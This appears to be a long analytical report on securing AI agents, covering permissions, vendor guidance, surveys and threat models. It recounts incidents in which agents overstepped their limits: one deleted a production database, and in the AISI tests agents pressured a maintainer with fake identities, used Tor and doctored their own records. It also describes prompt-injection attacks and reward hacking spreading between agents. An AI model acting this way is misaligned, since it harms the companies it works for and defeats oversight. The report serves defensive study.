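The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Similarly, Qu and colleagues found that removing a statement of scope made Claude Code more overeager. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, so each was complete and correct, whereas a busy developer would sometimes forget the limit that mattered.

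These results strengthen the case for human judgement, but suggest that it is most useful when the task is assigned. The person assigning it often knows the rule the agent lacks, and can write "only my own branches, and nothing on the server" in a few seconds. That instruction informs every later decision, whereas the same person might overlook a colleague's branch in the thirtieth approval prompt of the afternoon.

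### What companies get by default

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default for individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

That exception had ended by late November. In version 2.1.283 and later, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider when someone opens a session in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Administrators can switch auto mode off, and people who had already chosen another default usually keep it. Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health data law, and for unattended runs. In unattended runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged for it.

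An Enterprise administrator who never made a decision about auto mode may therefore find after an update that a classifier has replaced the prompts. Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in its other apps.

### When a person should still decide

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its customers do this. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but reads every comment that Claude drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

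Anthropic selected these customers for publicity, so they don't show how common such caution is. But their choices make sense because the actions are hard to undo, there are few enough of them to read properly, and judging them requires knowledge a classifier doesn't have, such as how a colleague will take a comment. The same reasoning applies to the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example, where the question was whether the company wanted a new contract.

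Companies can reserve such decisions for people without returning to constant prompts. In Claude Code, a rule set to "ask" forces a prompt even in auto mode, so a team could let the classifier handle routine commands and require a person to approve every deletion on the shared server. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar tiers in other products. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who needs to change the details of an action rather than only accept or refuse it.

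The remaining prompts have to be worth reading. According to the *Consensus*, Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A prompt is safer if the harness builds it from the tool call instead of the agent's description. For the branches, the prompt could list all 40 with their owners and show whether the server keeps a copy, so the developer would have a good chance of noticing a colleague's name.

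## Do organisations follow the guidance on agent permissions?

Several organisations have published advice on how companies should combine identities, narrow credentials, containment and approvals. They agree on the main principles but differ on some important details. Surveys from 2026 suggest that most companies apply the principles only partly.

### What the guidance has in common

OpenAI's guide for security managers (August 2026) and Microsoft's guidance (July 2026) give detailed advice on deploying agents. Google's Secure AI Framework covers AI security more broadly, and its principles for agents say they should have identifiable human controllers, limited powers and actions that people can observe. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which ranks risks and suggests defences. The US National Institute of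 Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly asked questions so far. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), it asks for views on how companies should identify agents, verify their credentials and decide what they may do.

| Principle | OpenAI | Microsoft | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | An identity separate from any employee's | A dedicated identity with a named owner and a stated purpose | NIST asks what the identity should contain |
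| Access limited to the task | Short-lived credentials for one resource and action | Roles for the smallest units of work | OWASP advises giving an agent no more autonomy than it needs |
| Distrust of retrieved content | Retrieved text must not be able to authorise a consequential action | Mentions prompt injection only as a reason not to rely on prompts | OWASP puts the hijacking of an agent's goal first on its list |
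| Enforcement outside the model | Limits that hold even if the agent is mistaken or misaligned | Every system rechecks the agent's role and scope on each call | OWASP wants the affected system, not the model, to authorise actions |
| Audit | Records that link the person, agent, task, action and effect | Logs that also show the role and scope the agent used | Google wants an agent's planning to be observable too |

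The agreement is less impressive than five independent endorsements would be, because the organisations draw on each other's work. OpenAI's guide cites NIST, Google, OWASP and the IETF draft on agent identity, which an OpenAI employee co-wrote.

The principles also leave the hardest choice, how much access a task needs, to each company. One company might let its support agent read only the open ticket while another lets its agent read every customer's history, and both could say that they limit access to what the task needs.

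### Where the advice differs

OpenAI's guide distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews a proposed action and recommends escalation. It tells companies not to rely on advisory checks alone to stop an effect that must never happen automatically. But it also describes "guardian agents", which quickly evaluate and authorise access, as a helpful enforcement measure. OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex lets a model approve requests to act outside the sandbox. Auto-review follows the guide only if another control stops the worst actions that the model could approve by mistake.

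Microsoft recommends hard limits on access, with an extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. Its guidance gives no role to models that review an agent's actions. Google combines hard limits with model review in Chrome, where a model can veto an action and a separate restriction limits which websites the agent can use. How much these differences matter depends on which effects a company decides must never happen automatically. If it chooses only a few, a model may end up making most of the decisions.

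The organisations also differ on whose authority an agent should use. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated authority or a mixture. It tells them to document and enforce their choice in advance, but doesn't recommend an option. OpenAI wants agents to get access the way other software does, even when their actions are closely tied to a user. In its advice on excessive agency, OWASP recommends that actions taken for a user run in that user's context, with the fewest privileges possible.

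If Maria's invoice agent uses only its own authority, it might show her a record she isn't allowed to open. If it depends on her authority, it may stop working when she changes jobs. Delegation prevents the first problem, but only for agents that act for a user.

In a concept paper, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Microsoft prefers a stable identity with temporary permissions. OpenAI describes identity as a combination of the agent's software, the running instance and the task, so part of it changes with every task. Either approach can produce a usable log, but a company with agents from several suppliers may have to reconcile the two.

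Responsibility is harder to divide when a vendor hosts the agent. According to OpenAI, the provider is then often responsible for securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach and when it needs approval. If the provider stores credentials, it must protect them, while the customer must restrict and check the access those credentials give. The customer also remains responsible for any connector it runs, even if a hosted agent calls it.

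OpenAI sells hosted agents, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided between vendor and customer. But Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, assigns even more responsibility to the customer. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Nandakumara as saying that "the vendor is never the answer" when someone asks who is accountable for an agent's mistakes. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the agent should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for the limits on its access. Financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes of AI.

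The two positions are compatible, because a provider can be responsible for securing its service while the customer is responsible for what the agent does. In practice, though, customers have to rely on controls they often can't inspect. OpenAI advises them to find out what evidence the provider can supply. Public documentation may not be enough, since more than half of the safety entries in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no public information.

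### What NIST has settled

NIST could eventually resolve some of these differences. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about agent security. According to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

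*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) examined the responses to NIST's request for information. Respondents' most common requests included an enforcement layer that follows fixed rules, agent identities with limited credentials, least privilege, and human oversight that increases with risk. This closely matches the advice from OpenAI and Microsoft. However, people who file responses usually work on the subject, so their agreement is weak evidence of what ordinary companies do.

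NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February. Through it, NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, works to remove barriers to shared protocols, and researches how agents can prove their identity. The initiative does not itself impose requirements on companies.

The identity project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, and still describes the project to demonstrate the technology as "planned". The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". It lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and says NIST will release resources and review feedback continuously.

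NIST has begun a series of blog posts. In the first, published in August and drawing on the public comments, NIST argued that many of the difficulties with agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* summarises these issues as shared credentials, long-lasting tokens, broad roles and too many approval requests. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

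Other standards work is also unfinished. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the problem of identifying agents came up in several groups at the IETF's latest meeting. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A company that wants to follow the guidance therefore has to choose among principles from several organisations and has no finished NIST standard to test itself against.

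### What companies say they do

Two surveys from 2026 compare companies' confidence in their controls with the controls they use. Zorz reports on one of them, a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, for the news site Help Net Security. Nandakumara comments on it in the article. Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, may well have sponsored the research.

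Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, conducted the other survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Their organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
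|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | They let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Help Net Security | They have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Help Net Security | They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| EMA | They are confident that their agents don't have more access than they need | 94% |
| EMA | They give agents only the access they need | 33% |
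| EMA | They check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action | 34% |
| EMA | An agent has acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |

The 70% figure is the share of companies that let agents take actions without approval that would have needed it a year earlier, not the share that let agents do anything without approval. A company that replaced human approval of every shell command with a sandbox could have answered yes, and it might be safer as a result. It is more worrying that roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

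The fall from 84% to 49% suggests that many companies know which systems their agents use but can't reconstruct everything the agents did there. When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular option. Yet most agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat. The most popular choices included containment, human oversight, and instructions and constraints built into the AI.

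In the EMA survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no unnecessary access, which is different from being confident that agents stay within their task. Since 67% did not provide least-privilege access, at least 61% were confident without providing it (94 + 67 − 100). Some may have believed that their agents needed broad access. But the organisations without least privilege relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never, so many had little basis for that belief.

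According to TechInformed, the 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and the 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught first. With 202 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points on these figures. The survey also included organisations that were only evaluating agents, so it doesn't measure how often established deployments fail.

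Other surveys also found incomplete controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* that most agents lack distinct identities and inherit existing permissions. In another of its surveys, 31% of organisations had formally adopted a policy for governing agents, and only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that 46% of security chiefs agreed they could control what their agents interact with and 45% agreed they could authorise individual tool calls, but fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

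Okta, Cequence and Illumio sell products meant to fix these problems, so they benefit from finding them. Their surveys also differ too much to average meaningfully. However, the respondents were describing their own organisations' security and had some reason to overstate it. If they did, the real gap is wider than the survey results show.

### Why access stays broad

A company can agree with the guidance and still not follow it. In its account of common mistakes, Microsoft says the fastest way to create a lasting risk is to give an agent an owner's or administrator's role so that a pilot can proceed, and then never narrow it once the agent works.

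Suppose a company tests an agent that merges duplicate customer records, and the agent stops because it can't edit one type of record. Finding the exact permission it needs might take a week, so the company makes it an administrator, which takes a minute. The pilot succeeds, and the company puts the agent into regular use as an administrator. By then, nobody knows which of its permissions the agent needs, and removing the wrong one would interrupt work that people depend on.

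A company notices immediately when an agent's role is too narrow, because a task fails, but it may not notice that a role is too broad until something goes wrong. Nandakumara gives a similar explanation, that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". OpenAI instead recommends that a company start with a narrow purpose and expand access as it gains evidence that the limits work.

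Temporary access causes similar trouble if it doesn't expire automatically, because the people who granted it may have moved to another project. In the EMA survey, companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. Cequence Security says that many of these pilots had real access to company systems and credentials that nobody removed. Anyone who finds an abandoned agent's credentials may still be able to use them.

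When agents share a key, the logs may not show which one used it, which helps to explain why so few companies can audit every action. Microsoft says some investigations stall even though logs exist, because the company never established whose authority the agent was using. Logging only the model's responses also leaves gaps, because they don't show which tools it called or what permissions the other systems accepted, and companies may not notice these gaps until they need an audit trail.

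### Is practice catching up?

These surveys don't track the same companies' controls over time, so they can't directly show whether companies are moving closer to the guidance. The only comparison with a year earlier shows agents gaining authority. In the same survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Organisations come closest to following the guidance on human review. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but had a person review riskier actions, and another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. But when an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval, 11% blocked the action automatically, and 24% required only that someone log it, which may help an investigation but doesn't prevent the harm.

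Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of its customers' tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard is consistent with these results. A single approval step would count as a safeguard, whereas the guidance recommends several controls, so that if one fails the others still work.

For now, organisations' written policies are converging on the guidance much more than their practice is. They have adopted human review more readily than narrow roles and clear ownership, because they can add review to an agent that already works, while the other two take effort before the agent has proved useful. More guidance is unlikely to change this by itself. Products could help by making credentials expire automatically and blocking agents that have no named owner, because these controls don't depend on anyone revisiting the agent's setup after the pilot.

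## How do these designs change the threats to a deployment?

Some controls act before an agent chooses a harmful action, some when it attempts the action, and some only after the damage. For example, a fixed plan keeps hostile text from influencing which payments an agent chooses, a spending limit blocks payments that exceed it, and a backup helps restore lost data afterwards. Companies need to check their controls against each threat separately, because a design that removes one threat may do nothing about another.

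The table covers seven threats, which overlap with the classes of attack and failure in OpenAI's guide. A design counts as removing a threat if it blocks that threat completely when it works as intended. The entries are based on how each control works, not on a trial comparing them.

| Threat | What removes it | What only limits the damage | What does little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted content, but only for actions outside the plan | Narrow credentials, sandboxes, rules at the resource, approvals | Login checks, because the agent's credentials are genuine |
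| Overeager action | Nothing in general, though a credential that can't delete rules out deletion | Sandboxes, approvals, delayed deletion | Filters that look for hostile text |
| Stolen credentials | Nothing in general, though keeping secrets away from the agent prevents theft through it | Short expiry, narrow scope, tokens tied to a key | Fixed plans and action classifiers, which the thief bypasses |
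| Compromised tool | Blocking each change until a reviewer passes it, if the reviewer finds the fault | Sandboxes, network limits, read-only credentials | A fixed plan that includes the tool |
| Poisoned memory | Starting each task without stored text | Labels on stored text, narrow credentials | Short-lived tokens, because the text outlasts them |
| Data disclosure | Denying access to the data, or closing every route out | Narrower reading rights, network limits, labels on data | Backups and delayed deletion |
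| Errors that spread between agents | Keeping the agents' work and messages apart | Checks on the final result, early warnings | Testing each agent alone |

Narrow credentials help against most of these threats, but in the incidents below, someone had usually granted the harmful permission for an ordinary reason.

### A deletion without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found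 one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The project's written rules prohibited it from taking destructive steps unless the user asked for them.

Crane and the hosting company, Railway, disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but that the set-up process didn't make clear which one to pick. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment, but mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that users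 connect through OAuth. Even a token limited to the production environment might therefore have been able to delete the production database, although PocketOS needed the token only for domains.

Filtering out hostile text would have made no difference, because there was no hostile text. A plan fixed in advance would have stopped the agent at the mismatched credential and left the job unfinished. A sandbox would have helped only if it hid the file containing the token, and many sandboxes restrict reading much less than writing.

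Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and its customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records. Railway has since recovered all the data. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway has now added the same delay to the older route the agent used. The delay protects customers whichever token an agent finds, as long as someone notices the deletion within two days.

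### Access wider than the task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

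AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The same access let them create accounts, post code and send files to strangers without breaking out of the sandbox, which they never tried to do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

A list of approved sites might not have prevented this, because the agent posted the malicious code on GitHub, which is also a common source of tools. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks and will require a reason for granting internet access.

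The activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but an agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a company needs logs that its agents can't alter.

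Searching records afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests but found only three of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems, because it had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

AISI's test conditions were unusual, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the task's scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the case an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. Isolation has also failed in some laboratory evaluations.

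An agent can also harm a company that doesn't run it, and the company can protect itself only with controls on its own resources. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) recounts how an agent took customer records from WorkOS, a developer infrastructure company, in October. A researcher then told WorkOS that the agent had been running security benchmarks and had left its test environment. WorkOS didn't control that environment, but it did control the internal sales tool that the agent reached from the public internet. It removed public access to the tool after noticing an unusual number of queries.

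### From an outsider's text to a stolen token

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. According to the security vendor Nightfall AI's *2026 AI Agent Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's email could make the assistant collect data from the user's files and Teams messages and send it out through a trusted channel. The user didn't have to open the email. Copilot had permission to read both the private files and the outsider's message, and it could send data out.

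*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in Salesforce's agents. Attackers could have extracted customer data through the lookups that computers make to find a website's address, which controls on web traffic alone would miss. Both disclosures describe possible attacks, not known thefts. Blocking the route would stop the leak in each case, but the company first has to know every route data could take out.

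An attack on Cline, which makes a coding agent, went further. In December 2025, the company set up an agent to sort problem reports that users post on GitHub. According to Cline's account, as quoted on the link blog skybrian, any GitHub user could post a report, and the agent reading it could run shell commands. An outsider could therefore write text that led the agent to run their code.

The sorting job had no access to the secrets for publishing new versions of Cline (Willison, 2026), which should have limited the damage. But it shared a store of temporary build files with the job that did. The attacker reportedly used this shared store to obtain publishing credentials (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*). On 17 February 2026, someone used a still-valid token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

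Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the false version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, without the user's consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads and describes OpenClaw as another AI agent with full access to the computer. Cline says the release contained no malicious code, but the attacker could have chosen a more harmful package.

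For Cline, the incident combined prompt injection with a stolen credential. For the people who downloaded the release, it was a compromised tool. Different controls could have interrupted it at each stage:

- An agent that sorts reports needs to read them and choose a label. Without a shell, it couldn't have run the attacker's code.
- Separate storage for the two jobs would have kept a manipulated sorting agent away from the release process.
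- A publishing token that expired after each release would have left the thief with something useless.
- A sandbox on the user's computer could have limited what the unwanted package did, but not prevented its release.

Cline had kept the publishing secrets out of the sorting job, but a compromised agent could still affect the company's releases. A review that listed only the agent's credentials would have missed this, because the connection ran through storage that another job trusted.

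### Disclosure without a thief

Agents also disclose data when nobody attacks them. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 images to public code repositories, some of which showed customer records or unreleased features. The agents were allowed to take screenshots of their work and to post publicly. Each permission is reasonable in a project without confidential data.

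*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine review. The assistant read all the computer's environment variables, which programs often use to store secrets, and exposed live passwords. The article draws on data from a security vendor, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But agents that run under a developer's account commonly have permission to read these variables.

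Neither case involved hostile text or a stolen login. Data labels like those in CaMeL could block a confidential screenshot from reaching a public page, but only if the screenshot had been labelled confidential. It is simpler to run the agent without the secrets and let it post only to private repositories. A delay or a backup wouldn't help, because a copy may already exist elsewhere.

### Text that outlasts its task

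Poisoned memory carries hostile or mistaken text from one task to another. For example, an outsider's email might lead an assistant to store a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account. A week later, the assistant could use the note while paying an invoice, even if that day's messages contained nothing hostile. OpenAI advises companies to isolate and review stored text, and to test that it can't silently redirect sensitive actions.

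A fixed plan protects the later payment only if the planning model treats the stored note as untrusted, so the note must be labelled as untrusted when the assistant saves it and keep that label. Short-lived tokens don't help, because the later task receives new ones. A payment system that accepted only verified bank details would stop the payment whatever the assistant had stored.

Clearing an agent's memory stops text from carrying over to later runs unless the text survives somewhere else. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. Internet access let the agents use a public website as a shared memory, although nobody had given them one.

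### How cheating spreads between agents

Errors can also spread between agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that required a wrong answer, so correct programs failed it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and forbade writing code to fit particular tests, so any agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

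In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' earlier code. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted programs that cheated and rejected honest ones. The table shows how often agents cheated in the main comparisons, all of which used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
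|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty file, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70%, compared with 32% after an empty file |
| On a new problem, as a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39%, compared with 32% |

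Agents cheated even without an example to copy. One sentence saying that passing code would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, whereas only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without that sentence. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. A teammate's cheat also shows them a method that works, which may explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

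The AI reviewer's results matter most for permissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Rejecting the code kept it out of the accepted work but left it in the file for other agents to copy. The reviewer would probably reject most of the copies, but more attempts make it more likely that a cheat gets through. Suppose a reviewer that misses one cheat in ten checks the work of 100 agents. On average, 0.7 cheats would get through if seven agents cheated, and 3.4 if 34 did.

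Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one agent in each network set to cheat. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and none of the code was labelled. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, and the overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

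These results may not apply elsewhere, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about four-fifths of them used one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test each time. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't rely on choosing a particular developer's model.

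A less controlled study by Google DeepMind found a similar pattern. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

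Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about how strong such influence is in less controlled settings. In one of this year's incidents, agents probably found the message board that spread the bad behaviour only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees, so they are better evidence of cause, though in a narrower setting.

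Separate workspaces would prevent this kind of spread, but teams of agents are useful partly because the agents build on each other's work. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the copying. Starting a fresh agent for each task removes most of the carry-over, although an attacker could write more persuasive notes than the ones in Vaid's experiment.

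### What the controls themselves expose

A gateway or credential store concentrates access in one place. Suppose a company has 30 agents, each holding a key to a different system. If it moves the keys into a single vault, a manipulated agent can no longer reveal its key, but anyone who breaks into the vault gets all 30. If each key had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and the vault has a 0.5% chance of being broken into, the expected number of stolen keys per year falls from 0.6 to 0.15. However, a break-in would expose all 30 systems at once, and a company that could survive losing one might not survive that. Separate vaults for the most sensitive systems would reduce this risk. After a break-in, the company would also have to revoke any tokens the vault had already issued.

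Any service that relays an agent's messages can expose what they contain. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-month test in which the security researcher HD Moore sent nearly two million unique fake secrets through AI services. Each secret went to only one provider, so any later attempt to use it identified the source of the leak. Moore found that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it and that some resellers logged prompts. The test didn't cover gateways that companies run for themselves, but these can similarly read everything they relay. The findings strengthen the case for keeping credentials out of prompts and for asking what a gateway records before routing every agent through it.

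Relying on one action classifier concentrates risk in a different way. If an attacker tries the same trick on 100 agents, each checked by a separate reviewer who misses such tricks 10% of the time, about ten attempts succeed, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If a single classifier with the same miss rate checks all the agents and always gives the same verdict, there is a 10% chance that all 100 attempts succeed and a 90% chance that none do. The average number of successes is the same in both cases. Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, because they sometimes judge the same action differently when they see it again.

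Using the same model as both agent and reviewer seems likely to make this worse, since the two could share blind spots. Vaid's evidence is more encouraging, because the reviewer was the same model as the agents and still rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Those cheats were fairly obvious, though, so the result may not hold for an action that looks like ordinary progress. Fixed limits at the affected system offer better protection because they can still work when the classifier fails.

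Dividing a job among agents lets a company give each one narrower access, which limits what a misled agent can do. But it also requires the agents to trust what they receive from each other, and narrower access can't stop an agent from accepting a false report. An agent that may only prepare payments can still pass a forged invoice to the agent that may send them, and the second agent may treat the invoice as already checked. The agent that sends payments therefore has to check the invoice against the company's records itself.

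### Do companies with narrow access have fewer incidents?

*The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (Teleport, 2026) reported an incident rate of 17% among organisations that gave their AI systems only the access they needed, compared with 76% among those that gave too much. These widely repeated figures come from telephone interviews that Eleven Market Research conducted in December 2025 with 205 security and infrastructure leaders, at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees in seven industries. Teleport, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing identities and access.

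The survey covered "AI in infrastructure", which included agents but also chat tools for searching company knowledge and software for detecting faults. Across the whole sample, 35% reported a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one.

Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but another of its results allows an estimate. It found that 70% of respondents gave AI more access than a person would get for the same work. If those respondents form the group with excessive access, the overall rate should be

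0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% = 58.3%,

which is very close to 59%. The group with narrow access would then contain about 61 organisations, of which about ten had an incident. The match also suggests that both rates include suspected incidents, and that Teleport may have measured excess by comparison with a human employee instead of by what the task required.

The 17% figure is based on about 61 organisations, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 28%, even if the sample was random. The gap is therefore too large to be chance, but it could have several explanations other than narrow access preventing incidents.

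Organisations that use AI more heavily probably give it wider access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. The incident rate was 84% in financial services, 79% among software companies and 44% in manufacturing. Teleport attributes the high rates to more advanced adoption. It calls access the best single predictor of incidents, but comparing predictors one at a time doesn't separate the effect of access from that of heavy use.

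Heavy use alone probably doesn't explain the entire gap. Suppose 80% of heavy users and 10% of light users have incidents, whatever access they grant their agents. To produce Teleport's figures, about 94% of the organisations with excessive access would have to be heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. A difference that large seems unlikely.

An incident could also change how someone answers the question about access, since the same person answered both questions. Someone whose AI system has just damaged something has learned that it had too much access, while someone whose system has caused no trouble may never have checked. Organisations that monitor their systems closely may also find more incidents and more unnecessary permissions.

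Another result from the survey shows why such comparisons shouldn't be read as causal. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, but that doesn't mean a company could halve its incidents by becoming less confident. Teleport avoids a causal claim about confidence, writing that it doesn't predict safety "regardless of the causal mechanism", but treats the result on access as a reason to buy the remedy.

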